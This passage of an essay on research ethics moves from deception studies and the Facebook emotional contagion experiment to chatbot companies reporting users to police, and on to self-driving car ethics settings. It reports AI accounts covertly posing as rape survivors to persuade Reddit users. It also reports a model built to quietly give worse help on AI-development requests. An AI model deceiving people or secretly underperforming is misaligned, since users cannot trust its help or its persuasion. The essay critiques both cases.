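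*Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research* (Wendler, 1996) describes how Michael Fleming's team hid questions about drinking in a general health questionnaire to avoid putting people on their guard. The team first ran a surrogate study, surveying people who knew about the deception. They then gave the questionnaire to people who didn't know, told them the truth afterwards and asked how they felt. A third were upset, and a third of the upset participants would not take part in such research again.

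Fleming concluded that the method was acceptable because eight in nine participants either weren't upset or would take part again. Wendler focuses on the other one in nine, who were upset and wouldn't take part again. The deception was about as mild as possible, and Wendler suspects that many of these people objected to being deceived at all, whatever the subject. Their true share may be higher, because people don't like to think of themselves as victims.

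### Agreeing in advance to be misled

Researchers can instead ask the participants themselves, as long as they ask about deception in general without revealing the particular lie. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, call this authorised deception. Before signing up, participants read that "the investigators have intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study". They also read that an ethics committee has checked the description of the major risks, and that they will be told the truth at the end. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* suggests also naming the topic of the deception. Participants in a drug trial might agree to be deceived about how effective the pills are, but about nothing else.

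Unlike surrogates, who know the whole plan but take no part in it, people who authorise deception take part without knowing all of it. Their agreement resembles the kind Bok wanted for unmarked police cars, where citizens accept the method without knowing about each use of it.

The usual worry is that the warning will make participants suspicious and spoil the results. Miller and colleagues found little evidence of this, but there was little evidence either way. In one experiment, psychology students expected painful electric shocks that never came. Those who had read that psychologists occasionally deceive people were as anxious as the rest, and their pulse and breathing rates were no different. In another, with 68 students, a warning that "you may be purposefully misinformed" made no difference to how they assigned responsibility in a rape case. But psychology students may expect deception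 anyway. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* adds that patients might worry about what the researchers were hiding.

A warning may not reassure people much either. In Desposato (2015), *What Scholars and Citizens Think of Experimental Ethics*, American political scientists rated the acceptability of a laboratory experiment on a 7-point scale. Deceiving the participants lowered the rating by 0.56 points, and warning them beforehand raised it by only 0.15, a difference that could be due to chance.

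Authorised deception has one clear advantage over a survey of surrogates: people can refuse to take part. Miller and colleagues use this point effectively to answer researchers who fear that a warning would put volunteers off. They argue that if it did, this would show that people don't want to be deceived, and would cast doubt on deceiving them without a warning.

### Twelve experiments and two questions

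For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 of its users saw, showing some fewer cheerful posts from their friends and others fewer gloomy ones. Researchers found that the first group's own posts became very slightly gloomier and the second group's very slightly more cheerful. When the results came out in June 2014, many people were furious that nobody had asked the users. The research article had argued that users consented by accepting the company's data policy when they joined.

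That September, Schechter and Bravo-Lillo (2014), in *Ethical-Response Survey Report*, surveyed people about this experiment, which they called the emotional contagion study, and eleven others. They hoped researchers would eventually use such surveys before running an experiment. They described each experiment in at most 350 words, then asked respondents whether they would want someone they cared about to take part and whether the researchers should be allowed to proceed.

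Schechter and Bravo-Lillo asked about a loved one because people may be reluctant to admit that they are vulnerable themselves. They always put this question first, so that respondents would think about the participants before deciding whether to allow the experiment.

They recruited 105 workers on Mechanical Turk and dropped six who had finished in under twelve minutes, leaving 99. To reach a different kind of person, Schechter handed out 105 envelopes, each with a five-dollar bill taped to it, to people arriving for jury service at a Seattle courthouse. Thirty-two sent back the survey. The table gives the share who answered "no" for nine of the experiments.

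| Experiment | Workers: would not include loved one | Workers: should not proceed | Jurors: would not include loved one | Jurors: should not proceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask people their favourite colour | 5% | 3% | 6% | 13% |
| Slow down some web searches slightly | 14% | 11% | 25% | 22% |
| Tell users how many friends use a security feature | 20% | 16% | 25% | 28% |
| Send students fake emails asking for passwords | 39% | 28% | 41% | 38% |
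| Present bad dating matches as good ones, and the reverse | 47% | 34% | 39% | 39% |
| Facebook's emotional contagion study | 52% | 46% | 56% | 59% |
| Make visitors' browsers request possibly censored sites | 72% | 52% | 66% | 50% |
| Trick computers in China into contacting a banned service | 73% | 54% | 69% | 50% |
| Secretly watch men at urinals | 69% | 63% | 72% | 69% |

The first and last rows are baselines. Schechter and Bravo-Lillo's earlier survey had no baselines, so it could show only that people disliked one experiment more than another. The favourite-colour study shows how many people will object to almost anything. One juror thought it violated "the privacy of an individual's opinion", but most of those who objected and gave a reason thought it a waste of money. The urinal study, which psychologists published in 1976, shows the level of objection a researcher would want to avoid.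 On both questions, the online workers' answers put Facebook's experiment nearly three-quarters of the way from the harmless baseline to the objectionable one.

The online workers were more willing to allow each of the twelve experiments than to have someone they cared about take part. In Facebook's case, 53 of the 99 would have let the experiment go ahead, 24 of them "with caution", but 51 would have kept that person out. From the same answers, Facebook could have accurately reported that most people would allow the experiment, while a critic could have accurately reported that most would keep someone they cared about out of it.

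Some of this gap may come from the answers people could choose. The middle answer to the first question was "I have no preference", while the middle answer to the second was "Yes, but with caution", which gave uneasy people a way to avoid saying no. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the choices were the same for every experiment, yet the gap was about 20 percentage points for the two censorship experiments and only 5 or 6 for Facebook and the urinals. Perhaps people thought that research on censorship was worth doing but didn't want the police to suspect a relative. Few seem to have approved of the Facebook study while not wanting a relative to be part of it. The jurors' answers show less of a pattern, but there were only 32 jurors, so one person's answer changes a figure by three percentage points.

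The method needs surrogates who resemble the people affected, but in the Chinese case the respondents were Americans judging a risk to computer owners in China, whom the government might have punished for something they hadn't done. Ethics boards may also overlook such people. That experiment needed no review under the American rules for research on human subjects because it studied a network and not human behaviour.

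Experts' reactions are not a reliable guide to the public's. Desposato asked about 3,000 American citizens and about 1,700 political scientists to rate experiments in which a professor posts flyers to voters. When the voters didn't know about the experiment, the political scientists rated it 1.56 points lower out of 7, but the citizens rated it only 0.61 points lower. The political scientists also objected when a flyer might affect a close election, while the citizens hardly reacted. Desposato suspects that some citizens answered carelessly, which would make every difference in their ratings look smaller. Even so, Desposato estimates that as many as half of the people in a simple experiment of this kind might prefer to be left out.

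### Accepting two policies but not a test between them

Facebook's software was already choosing which posts people saw, and it continued to do so after the experiment, but the experiment caused an uproar that the everyday selection had not. Michelle Meyer and colleagues (2019) studied this kind of reaction. In one of their scenarios, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps when they insert a tube into a vein. The director could print the steps on the doctors' badges, put them on a poster, or try each with half of the patients to see which works better. Meyer and colleagues report, in a summary quoted in *Are randomised controlled trials ethical?*, that across 16 studies with 5,873 participants, people often approved of either policy for everyone but disapproved of the experiment comparing them.

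If they are right, a survey that finds support for a trade-off doesn't show that people would support every way of introducing it. People might accept either of two crash rules for a whole fleet but still object if a carmaker gave each rule to half of its cars to compare the injuries.

Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn replied in *The minimum mean paradox* (2019) that the result could come from the arithmetic. Suppose half of the respondents rate badges 5 and posters 2, and the other half do the reverse. Each policy then averages 3.5. Suppose also that everyone rates the experiment 2, because it will give some patients what that respondent considers the worse policy. The experiment looks much less popular than either policy, although nobody rated it below the policy they liked least. In general,

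average of min(*A*, *B*) ≤ min(average of *A*, average of *B*)

where *A* and *B* are one person's ratings of the two policies. The fair comparison is with the left-hand side, which requires knowing how each person rates both. As Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn explain in *Experimentation Aversion* (2019), correcting the analysis made the aversion disappear in the seven scenarios they tested.

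In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) had the same people rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. Some people objected to the experiment even though they approved of both policies. This shows that the reaction exists, but not how common it is outside these scenarios. Mazar and colleagues later reproduced the original result but got different results when they changed the scenarios, and concluded that the aversion to experiments was "neither generalizable nor robust". Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, object that Mazar and colleagues changed several things at once, including the number of hospitals each person judged. The safest course for a survey is to describe the rule together with how it would be introduced.

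### From an answer to a reaction

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would do in an imaginary choice and what they do in a real one. Economists have measured it most often with money. James Murphy and colleagues (2005) combined 28 studies that compared what people said they would pay with what they actually paid. In the median comparison, the stated amount was 1.35 times the real one, and in a few comparisons it was many times higher.

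Surveys about moral choices don't always err in the same direction, so dividing every result by 1.35 wouldn't correct them. Dries Bostyn and colleagues (2018) asked students in Belgium to choose between letting a machine give five mice a painful shock and pressing a button to shock a single mouse instead. Of the students who only imagined the choice, 66 per cent said they would press the button, while 84 per cent of those who stood in front of real cages pressed it. (The machine didn't shock any mice.) A survey would have underestimated how many people would make this trade-off.

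People can also be badly wrong about what an experience will be like. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. Milgram described the set-up to 14 psychology students, who guessed on average that about 1 per cent of volunteers would go on to the strongest shock, but 26 out of 40 did. Many volunteers were visibly distressed, yet Wilson reports that 83.7 per cent later said they were glad to have taken part. Wilson is wary of this figure because people who have just learned that a scientist tricked them may not judge clearly or answer frankly. They may also have wanted to make the best of it.

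News coverage can also change opinions, and Schechter and Bravo-Lillo's figures give a rough idea of how much. They report results for all 99 online workers and for the 76 who hadn't heard of the Facebook study, so we can work out the other 23 workers' answers by subtraction. Of the 76, 45 per cent would have kept a loved one out of the study and 39 per cent would have forbidden it. Of the 23 who had heard of it, the figures were 74 and 70 per cent. Hostile coverage may have persuaded them, or people who already distrusted Facebook may have been more likely to notice and remember the story. Either way, a company that surveys people who know nothing about its plan will probably find less opposition than it will face once newspapers report it.

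The descriptions are another weak point. Every description in this survey that included an experiment's purpose also included what researchers would fail to learn without it, which may have encouraged approval. But the description of the browser experiment omitted that its designers had chosen websites that governments were less likely to mind. Schechter and Bravo-Lillo admit that they may have failed to convey the benefits of the censorship research. Someone deciding whether a relative should take part would also want to ask questions, which survey respondents can't do.

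The two samples also differed in age and experience. The typical online worker was about 30 and the typical juror about 50, and 36 per cent of the workers had already taken part in a study involving deception, compared with 6 per cent of the jurors. Both groups still ranked the experiments in much the same order, which gives some reason to trust the ranking. The percentages are less certain because the sample was small. With 99 respondents, the 52 per cent for Facebook could easily be anything from 42 to 61, so the survey can't show that people minded that experiment more than the dating one.

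A much larger sample would make the percentages more precise but would still miss rare objections. If a company asked 300 people and none objected, as many as 1 per cent of its users could still object without making that result surprising. Among the 689,003 people in Facebook's experiment, that would be almost 7,000.

There is no agreed limit on how much objection a study can draw before it should stop. The baselines mark two points on the scale, but the limit could lie anywhere between them, and a different objectionable baseline would move the upper one. A fixed limit would also treat all objections alike, although five per cent of people fearing arrest might be a reason to cancel a study, while five per cent thinking it a waste of money is not. The survey invited respondents to explain their answers, and those explanations may be more useful than the totals because a researcher can act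 on them. For instance, if people mind being unable to leave an experiment, the researcher can let them leave.

The online workers' ranking of the experiments didn't match the amount of public anger either. They objected more to the censorship experiments than to Facebook's, but Facebook's made headlines around the world. Experts did object to the censorship papers, and a conference had rejected both on ethical grounds. Facebook's experiment may have drawn more public anger because hundreds of millions of people used the site and could imagine that they had been subjects. A survey can estimate what share of people will object, but a company also needs to know how many people will hear about the plan and think it concerns them.

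### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that AI had written them. Some comments claimed a personal history, such as being a rape survivor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In some cases, the software guessed a member's age, sex and politics from earlier posts and adapted its argument accordingly. When the moderators told members in April 2025, the news caused widespread outrage, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

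The researchers had argued that the experiment would work only if members didn't know about it. That was a reason not to warn the people in the experiment, but the team could still have surveyed a small sample beforehand. The forum had millions of members, so asking 200 of them would hardly have affected the results. The team could also have hidden its plan among eleven others, as in Schechter and Bravo-Lillo's survey, so that those 200 wouldn't have known which was real.

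Desposato's results suggest that such a survey would probably have found strong opposition, since many citizens did not want to be included even in a study that posted flyers. But the answers would have depended heavily on how the study was described. People might easily have accepted "AI accounts will take part in debates" but almost certainly not "AI accounts will pretend to be rape survivors." According to the moderators, the researchers also switched from arguments based on general values to arguments tailored to each person, without going back to their ethics committee. Approval of the first plan would have been weak evidence that people would accept the second.

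A survey also could not have added much to the evidence the team already had. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and the university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to follow the platform's rules. The moderators said afterwards that they would have refused permission if asked. Their statement matched a rule they had published before the experiment began, so hindsight is a less likely explanation.

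## Chatbots that report dangerous users: users, non-users and people at risk

The people in the Reddit experiment all belonged to one forum, whose moderators could answer on their behalf. When a chatbot company decides whether to report a user to the police, nobody can answer on behalf of everyone affected. The user may lose privacy and perhaps freedom. Someone the user has threatened may never have used the chatbot, yet may live or die depending on whether the company makes the report.

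Therapists faced this conflict long before software companies did. In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the University of California that he meant to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later he killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom their patient threatens. Many therapists now disclose this limit on confidentiality at the first session.

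The case also shows that telling the police is different from warning the person in danger. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, both describe contacting the police. OpenAI adds that in some sensitive cases it may contact others "best positioned to help". These could include the intended victim, but OpenAI doesn't promise that.

### From a flag to the police

According to OpenAI's April 2026 account, automated systems look at what users write and how they behave. When these systems flag an account, trained staff read the surrounding conversation and look for patterns over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, which assesses the risk against structured criteria. The company contacts the police only if that risk seems imminent and credible. A user doesn't have to name a target, a weapon and a date to meet this standard,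 because OpenAI recognises that a dangerous person may leave some of these out.

Anthropic's account is spread over several documents. Under its *Usage Policy* (2026), its Safeguards Team monitors use and can warn, limit or ban users. The rule on sharing data with the police is in the privacy policy. The website ConductAtlas has published a line-by-line comparison of that policy's January and July 2026 versions.

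| Stage | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Automated systems scan content and behaviour | The Safeguards Team runs detection and monitoring |
| Human review | Trained staff, then a deeper investigation of serious cases | A review team, according to a Florida arrest report |
| Standard for telling the police | "Imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | Good-faith belief that it is reasonably necessary to prevent "serious harm to any person or to property" |
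| Danger only to the user | No referral to the police, as of August 2025 | A separate protocol on suicide and self-harm |

Anthropic's standard is broader than OpenAI's because the harm doesn't have to be imminent and can be to property. It is also broader than the exception Anthropic described in 2025 for answering government requests, which required an emergency that might lead to "imminent physical harm or death". Although the standard permits broad reporting, Anthropic may in practice report only the gravest threats.

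The two companies also differ on self-harm. OpenAI said it would not refer such cases to the police because of the "uniquely private nature" of ChatGPT conversations, and it neither repeated nor withdrew that statement in April 2026. ChatGPT directs people to crisis lines instead of involving the police. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, the company may tell the parent about signs of acute distress without sharing the conversation. Anthropic's clause on "any person" seems to include the user, so it would at least allow a report that OpenAI said it would not make.

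### What a careful user would have learned

A ChatGPT user who found the April 2026 post would know most of the sequence, though not how likely an attack must be before OpenAI calls it credible. A Claude user would have to work harder to find this kind of information, because *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language summary of the July changes for users, does not mention the police. It covers connected apps, age checks and research studies, and mentions "clarity around when data may be shared with third parties".

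Anthropic's old policy already allowed it to disclose data when necessary to protect "the health and safety of you or any other person", so it could fairly regard the new clause as a clarification. But ordinary users would have learned far more from the word "police" than from "third parties", and Anthropic could easily have added it to the summary. The policy also lets users refuse to have their chats used to train Anthropic's models, but few would guess that the company will still use conversations flagged for safety review, partly to get better at detecting harmful content.

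Markus Brinsa, a consultant who writes about chatbot failures, makes the more general complaint in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) that Anthropic's policies cover what the company may do but not who decides, how fast or by what threshold. Like the bank with its fraud limit, Anthropic has a case for keeping its exact warning signs secret, but it has no such case for keeping secret the number of people it reports.

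Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026 and 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material. It gives no figure for threats of violence reported to the police. Anthropic's separate reports on government requests don't provide one either, because they count only cases in which the authorities approached the company. For the second half of 2025, they list 22 demands for user data and no emergency requests.

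Anthropic reversed 42,000 of the 398,000 bans that users appealed, or about one in nine. Most bans probably have nothing to do with violence, so this isn't the error rate for police reports. But a mistaken report would be harder to correct than a mistaken ban, because an appeal can't undo a visit from armed officers.

### The diary in Florida

On 26 September 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, as described in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's monitoring picked up the messages, human reviewers read them because they were so severe, and the company told the police. Deputies arrested her at home without incident, and prosecutors charged her with the felony of making a written threat of a mass shooting.

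The sheriff, whose office the woman had allegedly threatened, said she told investigators that she used AI like a "diary". He concluded that users "are never truly anonymous". Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, drew a more hostile conclusion, putting the story under the heading "Wire Tapped" and advising readers to watch what they tell Claude. The complaint about privacy came from commentators like him. The public knows the woman's own view only from the one word the sheriff reported.

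If the remark is accurate, it is good evidence that she didn't know the rule, but much weaker evidence that she would have rejected it. She might have thought it reasonable for a company to report threats of a shooting without thinking of her own words as a threat. The difference between a diary and a chat may also matter in court, because the Florida law applies to threats sent in a way that lets another person view them. Anthropic's staff can read a flagged chat, unlike a locked paper diary, so the review she apparently didn't know about may be part of what makes her words a crime.

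An earlier case had a different outcome, with no arrest or charges by early September. In August, a man in San Francisco told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. According to Brinsa, he wrote this on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic called the police at nine the following Tuesday morning. The man later told a newspaper that he had been joking. A delay of nearly four days is hard to reconcile with an immediate danger, though it fits Anthropic's wider standard.

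Anthropic was also judging a threat against its own staff. It had reason to take such threats seriously. Days later, guards stopped a man in its lobby who said an executive would be killed. Still, Bok would want someone else to check a decision made in this situation, and the police could check very little. The American Prospect reports that Anthropic refused to show them the messages, citing its internal policy. This protected some of the user's privacy, but officers had to rely on the intended victims' description of the messages to judge whether he might kill someone.

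### The silence before Tumbler Ridge

Ali reports in *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy* that on 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged and banned the killer's ChatGPT account in 2025. Some employees had considered alerting the police, but the company decided the case didn't meet its standard for a referral. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not reported the account.

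In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to share the killer's chat history with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province's privacy commissioner is also investigating and ordered OpenAI to produce documents. By the end of October, OpenAI had asked a court to review that order (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

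OraCore's *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test* argues that OpenAI should stop waiting for an "imminent and credible" risk, since it already had a signal strong enough for its software and staff to act on. But the same signal may have appeared in thousands of other accounts whose owners never hurt anyone, and the public hears about the one that came before a massacre. To judge fairly whether the threshold was too high, an outsider would need to read what OpenAI's reviewers read in 2025 and compare it with other cases they turned down. The public can't do this because OpenAI has refused to release the chats, and only the company could supply the other cases.

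Suppose OpenAI had called the police in 2025, and officers had visited the teenager and taken away any guns. The massacre would not have happened, but there would have been no proof that it was coming. The public would have seen something very like the Florida case, in which police turned up at someone's door because of words typed to a chatbot, and nobody was hurt. A report that prevents an attack therefore tends to look like an invasion of privacy, even though the company can look negligent if it makes no report and an attack follows.

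The two complaints also come from people in different positions. A Claude user can read the Florida story and imagine officers at the door. OpenAI's decision could harm the families in Tumbler Ridge whether or not they used ChatGPT, and no setting or subscription could have protected them. Some of these families sued OpenAI in the spring of 2026, months before the province did, but they could sue only after the harm was done. Governments have mostly pushed companies to do more. On 3 December 2026, a coalition of American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others to urge stronger safeguards against people planning gun violence, according to AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026).

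### How many harmless people for each attacker?

Neither case shows how many harmless people a company would report to catch one more attacker. The number may be large. Suppose, for example, that 100 million people use a chatbot, and 100 of them are planning an attack and mention it. The software flags 90 of the 100, and one in a thousand of the other users, or about 100,000 people. Staff then read all the flagged conversations and can apply a high or a low bar for calling the police.

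| Bar for a report | Attackers reported | Harmless users reported | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| Low | 80 | 1,000 | 20 |

The low bar catches 40 more attackers but produces 900 more needless reports, or 22.5 for each extra attacker. If preventing an attack justifies 50 needless reports, the company should choose the low bar, and if it justifies only 10, the company should keep the high one. Both calculations assume that reporting an attacker prevents the attack. The argument for the low bar weakens the more often reports fail, as one did in the Tarasoff case, when the police detained the right man and then released him.

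Beforehand, the low bar seems easy for users to accept, because a harmless user's average chance of a needless report is about 1 in 100,000 and users can also be victims of attacks. But the risk is uneven. Someone who asks only for recipes has almost none, while a crime novelist, a teenager who makes grim jokes or a man who vents his anger has much more. The angry man may also benefit most from having somewhere to talk. If he learns that staff may read his messages, he may stop writing them, and ChatGPT won't be able to suggest that he get help.

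Non-users face none of these drawbacks and share in the protection. They would therefore probably favour a lower threshold for reporting than users do, and people who fear a particular person, such as a violent former partner, would probably favour the lowest. But a woman who fears her former partner may be a user too. She might want the company to report his threats but keep her own account of the abuse away from its staff. Automated systems would have to scan both conversations to tell them apart.

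### What people think about it

No published survey seems to have asked both users and the general public about this choice while telling them how many reports would likely be mistaken. The closest evidence is about what people confide in chatbots. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that people were turning to ChatGPT for "deeply personal decisions", including life advice and support. The same post set off the first wave of anger about reports to the police, which suggests that many of these people had expected more privacy than they had. But the people who complained were self-selected, and nobody counted the users who read the news and did not object.

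Surveys about AI in general are somewhat relevant. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compared two representative surveys of Switzerland, each of about 1,500 people, one conducted before ChatGPT's release and one after. The share who found the use of AI "not acceptable at all" in the decisions described to them rose from 23 to 30 per cent, and support for leaving decisions entirely to humans rose from 18 to 26 per cent. The spread of chatbots had apparently not made the Swiss more comfortable with AI, though other events between the surveys may have contributed to the change.

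The result is a reason not to assume that people will accept a practice once they get used to the technology. It also suggests that human review matters to them, and both companies can say that a person reads a conversation before anyone calls the police. But human review is also the step that intrudes most on privacy. Someone who would hate to have software decide whether to report them may also hate to have a stranger read their private conversations, and a survey with questions only about "human oversight" would miss the second objection.

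If users view AI more favourably than non-users, experience may not be the cause, because people who already like AI are more likely to start using it. Although users are usually more favourable, they could be less favourable than non-users to police reports, because the company scans users' conversations. A useful survey would ask the same people about reporting twice, once as the writer of a misread message and once as the stranger mentioned in it. It would also state how many harmless people the company reports for each real threat.

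### Published rules for the model

Reports to the police depend on the company's staff, but a related trade-off arises in every conversation about violence, over how much the chatbot should tell the user. OpenAI sets out its rules for this in the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI says it aims to give users as much help and freedom as possible while limiting harm. For example, ChatGPT may discuss the history of a bombing but should leave out details that would help someone carry one out.

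As advance disclosure, such a document has advantages over terms of service because it gives reasons and examples that a critic can compare with what the model does. But it describes what training aims for, and the finished model may behave differently, just as a car may not follow its maker's published weights.

OpenAI has also asked people what they think of these rules. *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports a survey in which more than a thousand people ranked several possible replies to the same request, on subjects where values differ, and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared their rankings with those that followed from the Model Spec. The two mostly agreed, and where they didn't, OpenAI drew up possible changes. It adopted some and rejected others. For example, it kept its limits on political messages tailored to particular groups because of the danger of mass manipulation.

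So disagreement did change the rules, which doesn't happen in most consultations as far as anyone can show. But OpenAI chose the questions and decided which objections to accept. A thousand people is also a small sample for a product used all over the world, and their rankings of a model's replies can't show when they would want OpenAI's staff to call the police.

Anthropic's equivalent is Claude's constitution. The January 2026 version contains a test for manipulation. If Claude is influencing someone in a way that it would not be comfortable disclosing, "something has likely gone wrong". This is close to Kant's publicity test, applied to one conversation at a time. A chatbot could comfortably tell a man that it was explaining the risks of waiting to persuade him to see a doctor, but not that it was flattering him to keep him talking. The word "likely" makes the test a warning sign instead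 of a definition, which avoids some of the trouble Kant had with surprise raids.

In the constitution, Anthropic also tells Claude to rule out, for now, reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, because Anthropic thinks Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough and mistakes could be serious. If a user asks Claude whether it will report them, Claude could truthfully say "no", and the company's staff could still report them to the police. A fully honest answer would have to mention the staff.

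Anthropic failed a version of its own test in June 2026. It had programmed its new model, Claude Fable 5, to recognise requests to help build advanced AI models and to give less effective help without telling the user. The rule was in the system card, the long technical document that accompanies a new model. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes a "huge outcry". Anthropic then apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limit visible. According to Fortune (2026), it kept the limit, citing its ban on using Claude to build competing systems and the need to protect America's lead in AI.

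The protest therefore changed the disclosure but not the trade-off. That still mattered to the researchers affected, because if they know Claude is holding back, they can use another tool rather than risk building on bad advice. Like the bank, Anthropic could have argued that a disclosed limit is easier to get around. But most of the people it misled would have been customers doing ordinary technical work, who had good reason to want to know.

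Anthropic sought comments on the constitution from specialists in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology, and from earlier versions of Claude. It had consulted the public on an earlier set of rules. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, invited about a thousand Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They trained an experimental model on the rules that won broad support, and Anthropic later added one of the public's principles, on respect for disabled people, to the rules for Claude 3.

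When a company chooses rules by broad support, few people will object to them, but the rules leave out the questions that divide people. Participants split over one proposal to put the common good above individual rights and another to put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither became a rule, although a company has to choose between these priorities whenever it decides whether to report a user.

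## When users and the public disagree: a choice of settings or one rule for all

A carmaker that consulted the public about crash rules might get no rule on the questions that divide people, as happened when Anthropic consulted a thousand Americans. But the carmaker could let each owner choose, an option that a chatbot company mostly lacks. A personal setting is a trade-off that each user chooses, and a mandated setting is one that the law or the maker fixes for everyone. The Conversation's *Self-driving cars need adjustable ethics set by owners* reports a survey in which 44 per cent of respondents thought they should be able to choose how their car behaves in an emergency. About 33 per cent would leave the decision to lawmakers, and 12 per cent to the carmaker.

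### A knob for the owner

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagine a self-driving car with a three-position control. The "altruistic" setting puts other people's lives first, "egoistic" puts the passengers' lives first, and "impartial" counts all lives equally and so saves the larger number. The setting matters only when a passenger's life is at stake. If the car has to hit either one stranger or several, it always hits the one. Owners could change the setting to suit the trip, for instance when a child gets in.

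Real crashes have uncertain outcomes, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob with continuous settings. It gives the passenger's life a weight between 0 and 1, and a third party's life the remainder. Suppose swerving has a 50 per cent chance of killing the passenger, and driving straight on has a 70 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian. With both weights at 0.5, the weighted risks are 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for swerving and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for driving on, so the car swerves. If the owner raises the passenger's weight to 0.6, the risks become 0.30 and 0.28, and the car drives on. At 0.95, the car would drive on even if that were certain to kill the pedestrian and swerving carried only a 10 per cent risk of killing the passenger.

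The knob's main attraction is that somebody actually consents. An owner who has to set it before driving off has made a decision, unlike one who leaves a factory setting alone. *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (Nyholm, 2018) summarises Jason Millar's view that a car should act as a proxy for its owner's moral outlook.

Contissa and colleagues add a legal argument. Many legal systems have a defence called necessity, which excuses a driver who kills someone to escape death. A programmer can't easily use this defence, because the programmer is in no danger. If the passenger chooses the setting, the defence may apply, since the passenger's life is at stake. The passenger might still have to pay damages, and an insurer would probably charge more for a selfish setting.

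This stretches the necessity defence a long way, since Contissa and colleagues describe it as requiring a present danger that the person could not otherwise avoid. An owner setting the knob in the garage faces no such danger. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, concludes that neither carmakers nor private individuals may settle these dilemmas in advance, because the law lets them make life-or-death decisions only in emergencies.

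The pedestrian didn't choose the car's ethics setting either. Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* contrasts using a delivery driver to get a pizza with letting your car run him over to avoid hitting the back of a truck. The driver agreed to deliver the pizza, but nobody could presume that he would agree to be run over.

Lin has called adjustable settings a "terrible idea". Nyholm explains that some owners might, for example, choose on racist grounds. A carmaker could prevent that by not offering such options. Liability would be harder to avoid. Lin argues, and Contissa and colleagues accept, that a company offering an illegal setting is liable along with the user who picks it. Someone therefore still has to decide how selfish a setting may be, and Contissa and colleagues leave that limit to each legal system.

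### Why generous owners might change their minds

In the example of the million people who ride and walk, Ana lowered her own risk by choosing a protective car, whatever other owners did. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller use this kind of prisoner's dilemma to argue against personal settings. As Bracanović presents it, their argument works even if many owners start out generous.

1. Some owners set their cars to save the larger number, and others set theirs to protect themselves.
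2. The generous owners realise that the selfish ones are taking advantage of them, because selfish owners benefit from other people's sacrifices and make none.
3. The generous owners switch to selfish settings too.
4. In the end nobody is "ready to sacrifice themselves for the greater number", and more people die than if everyone had stayed generous.

Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should impose one setting on all manufacturers, with the maxim "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

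The prediction in step 3 may be too pessimistic. People keep giving blood even though most of their neighbours don't. Owners also can't see each other's settings, so a generous owner might never learn how many others were selfish. A carmaker that published the figures to be open could speed up the switch.

Bracanović also rejects mandated settings, because the state would take over people's moral decisions when they matter most and would use some people merely as a means to save others. He adds that even utilitarians should worry about the fear such a rule might cause, as they would if surgeons could kill patients for their organs. The comparison is less convincing for traffic, because people already live with a greater danger from human drivers and seldom think about it. Bracanović would prefer cars with no rule for choosing between lives. But a car without such a rule still has to take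 some path, and Geisslinger's team found that a planner that ignored risk exposed every group to more of it.

### Freedom above a public minimum

A government could instead ban certain behavior in all cars and leave the rest open. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) drew up rules for Germany's transport minister that could serve as such a minimum. Its fourteen members included a former constitutional judge, a philosopher, an auxiliary bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen.

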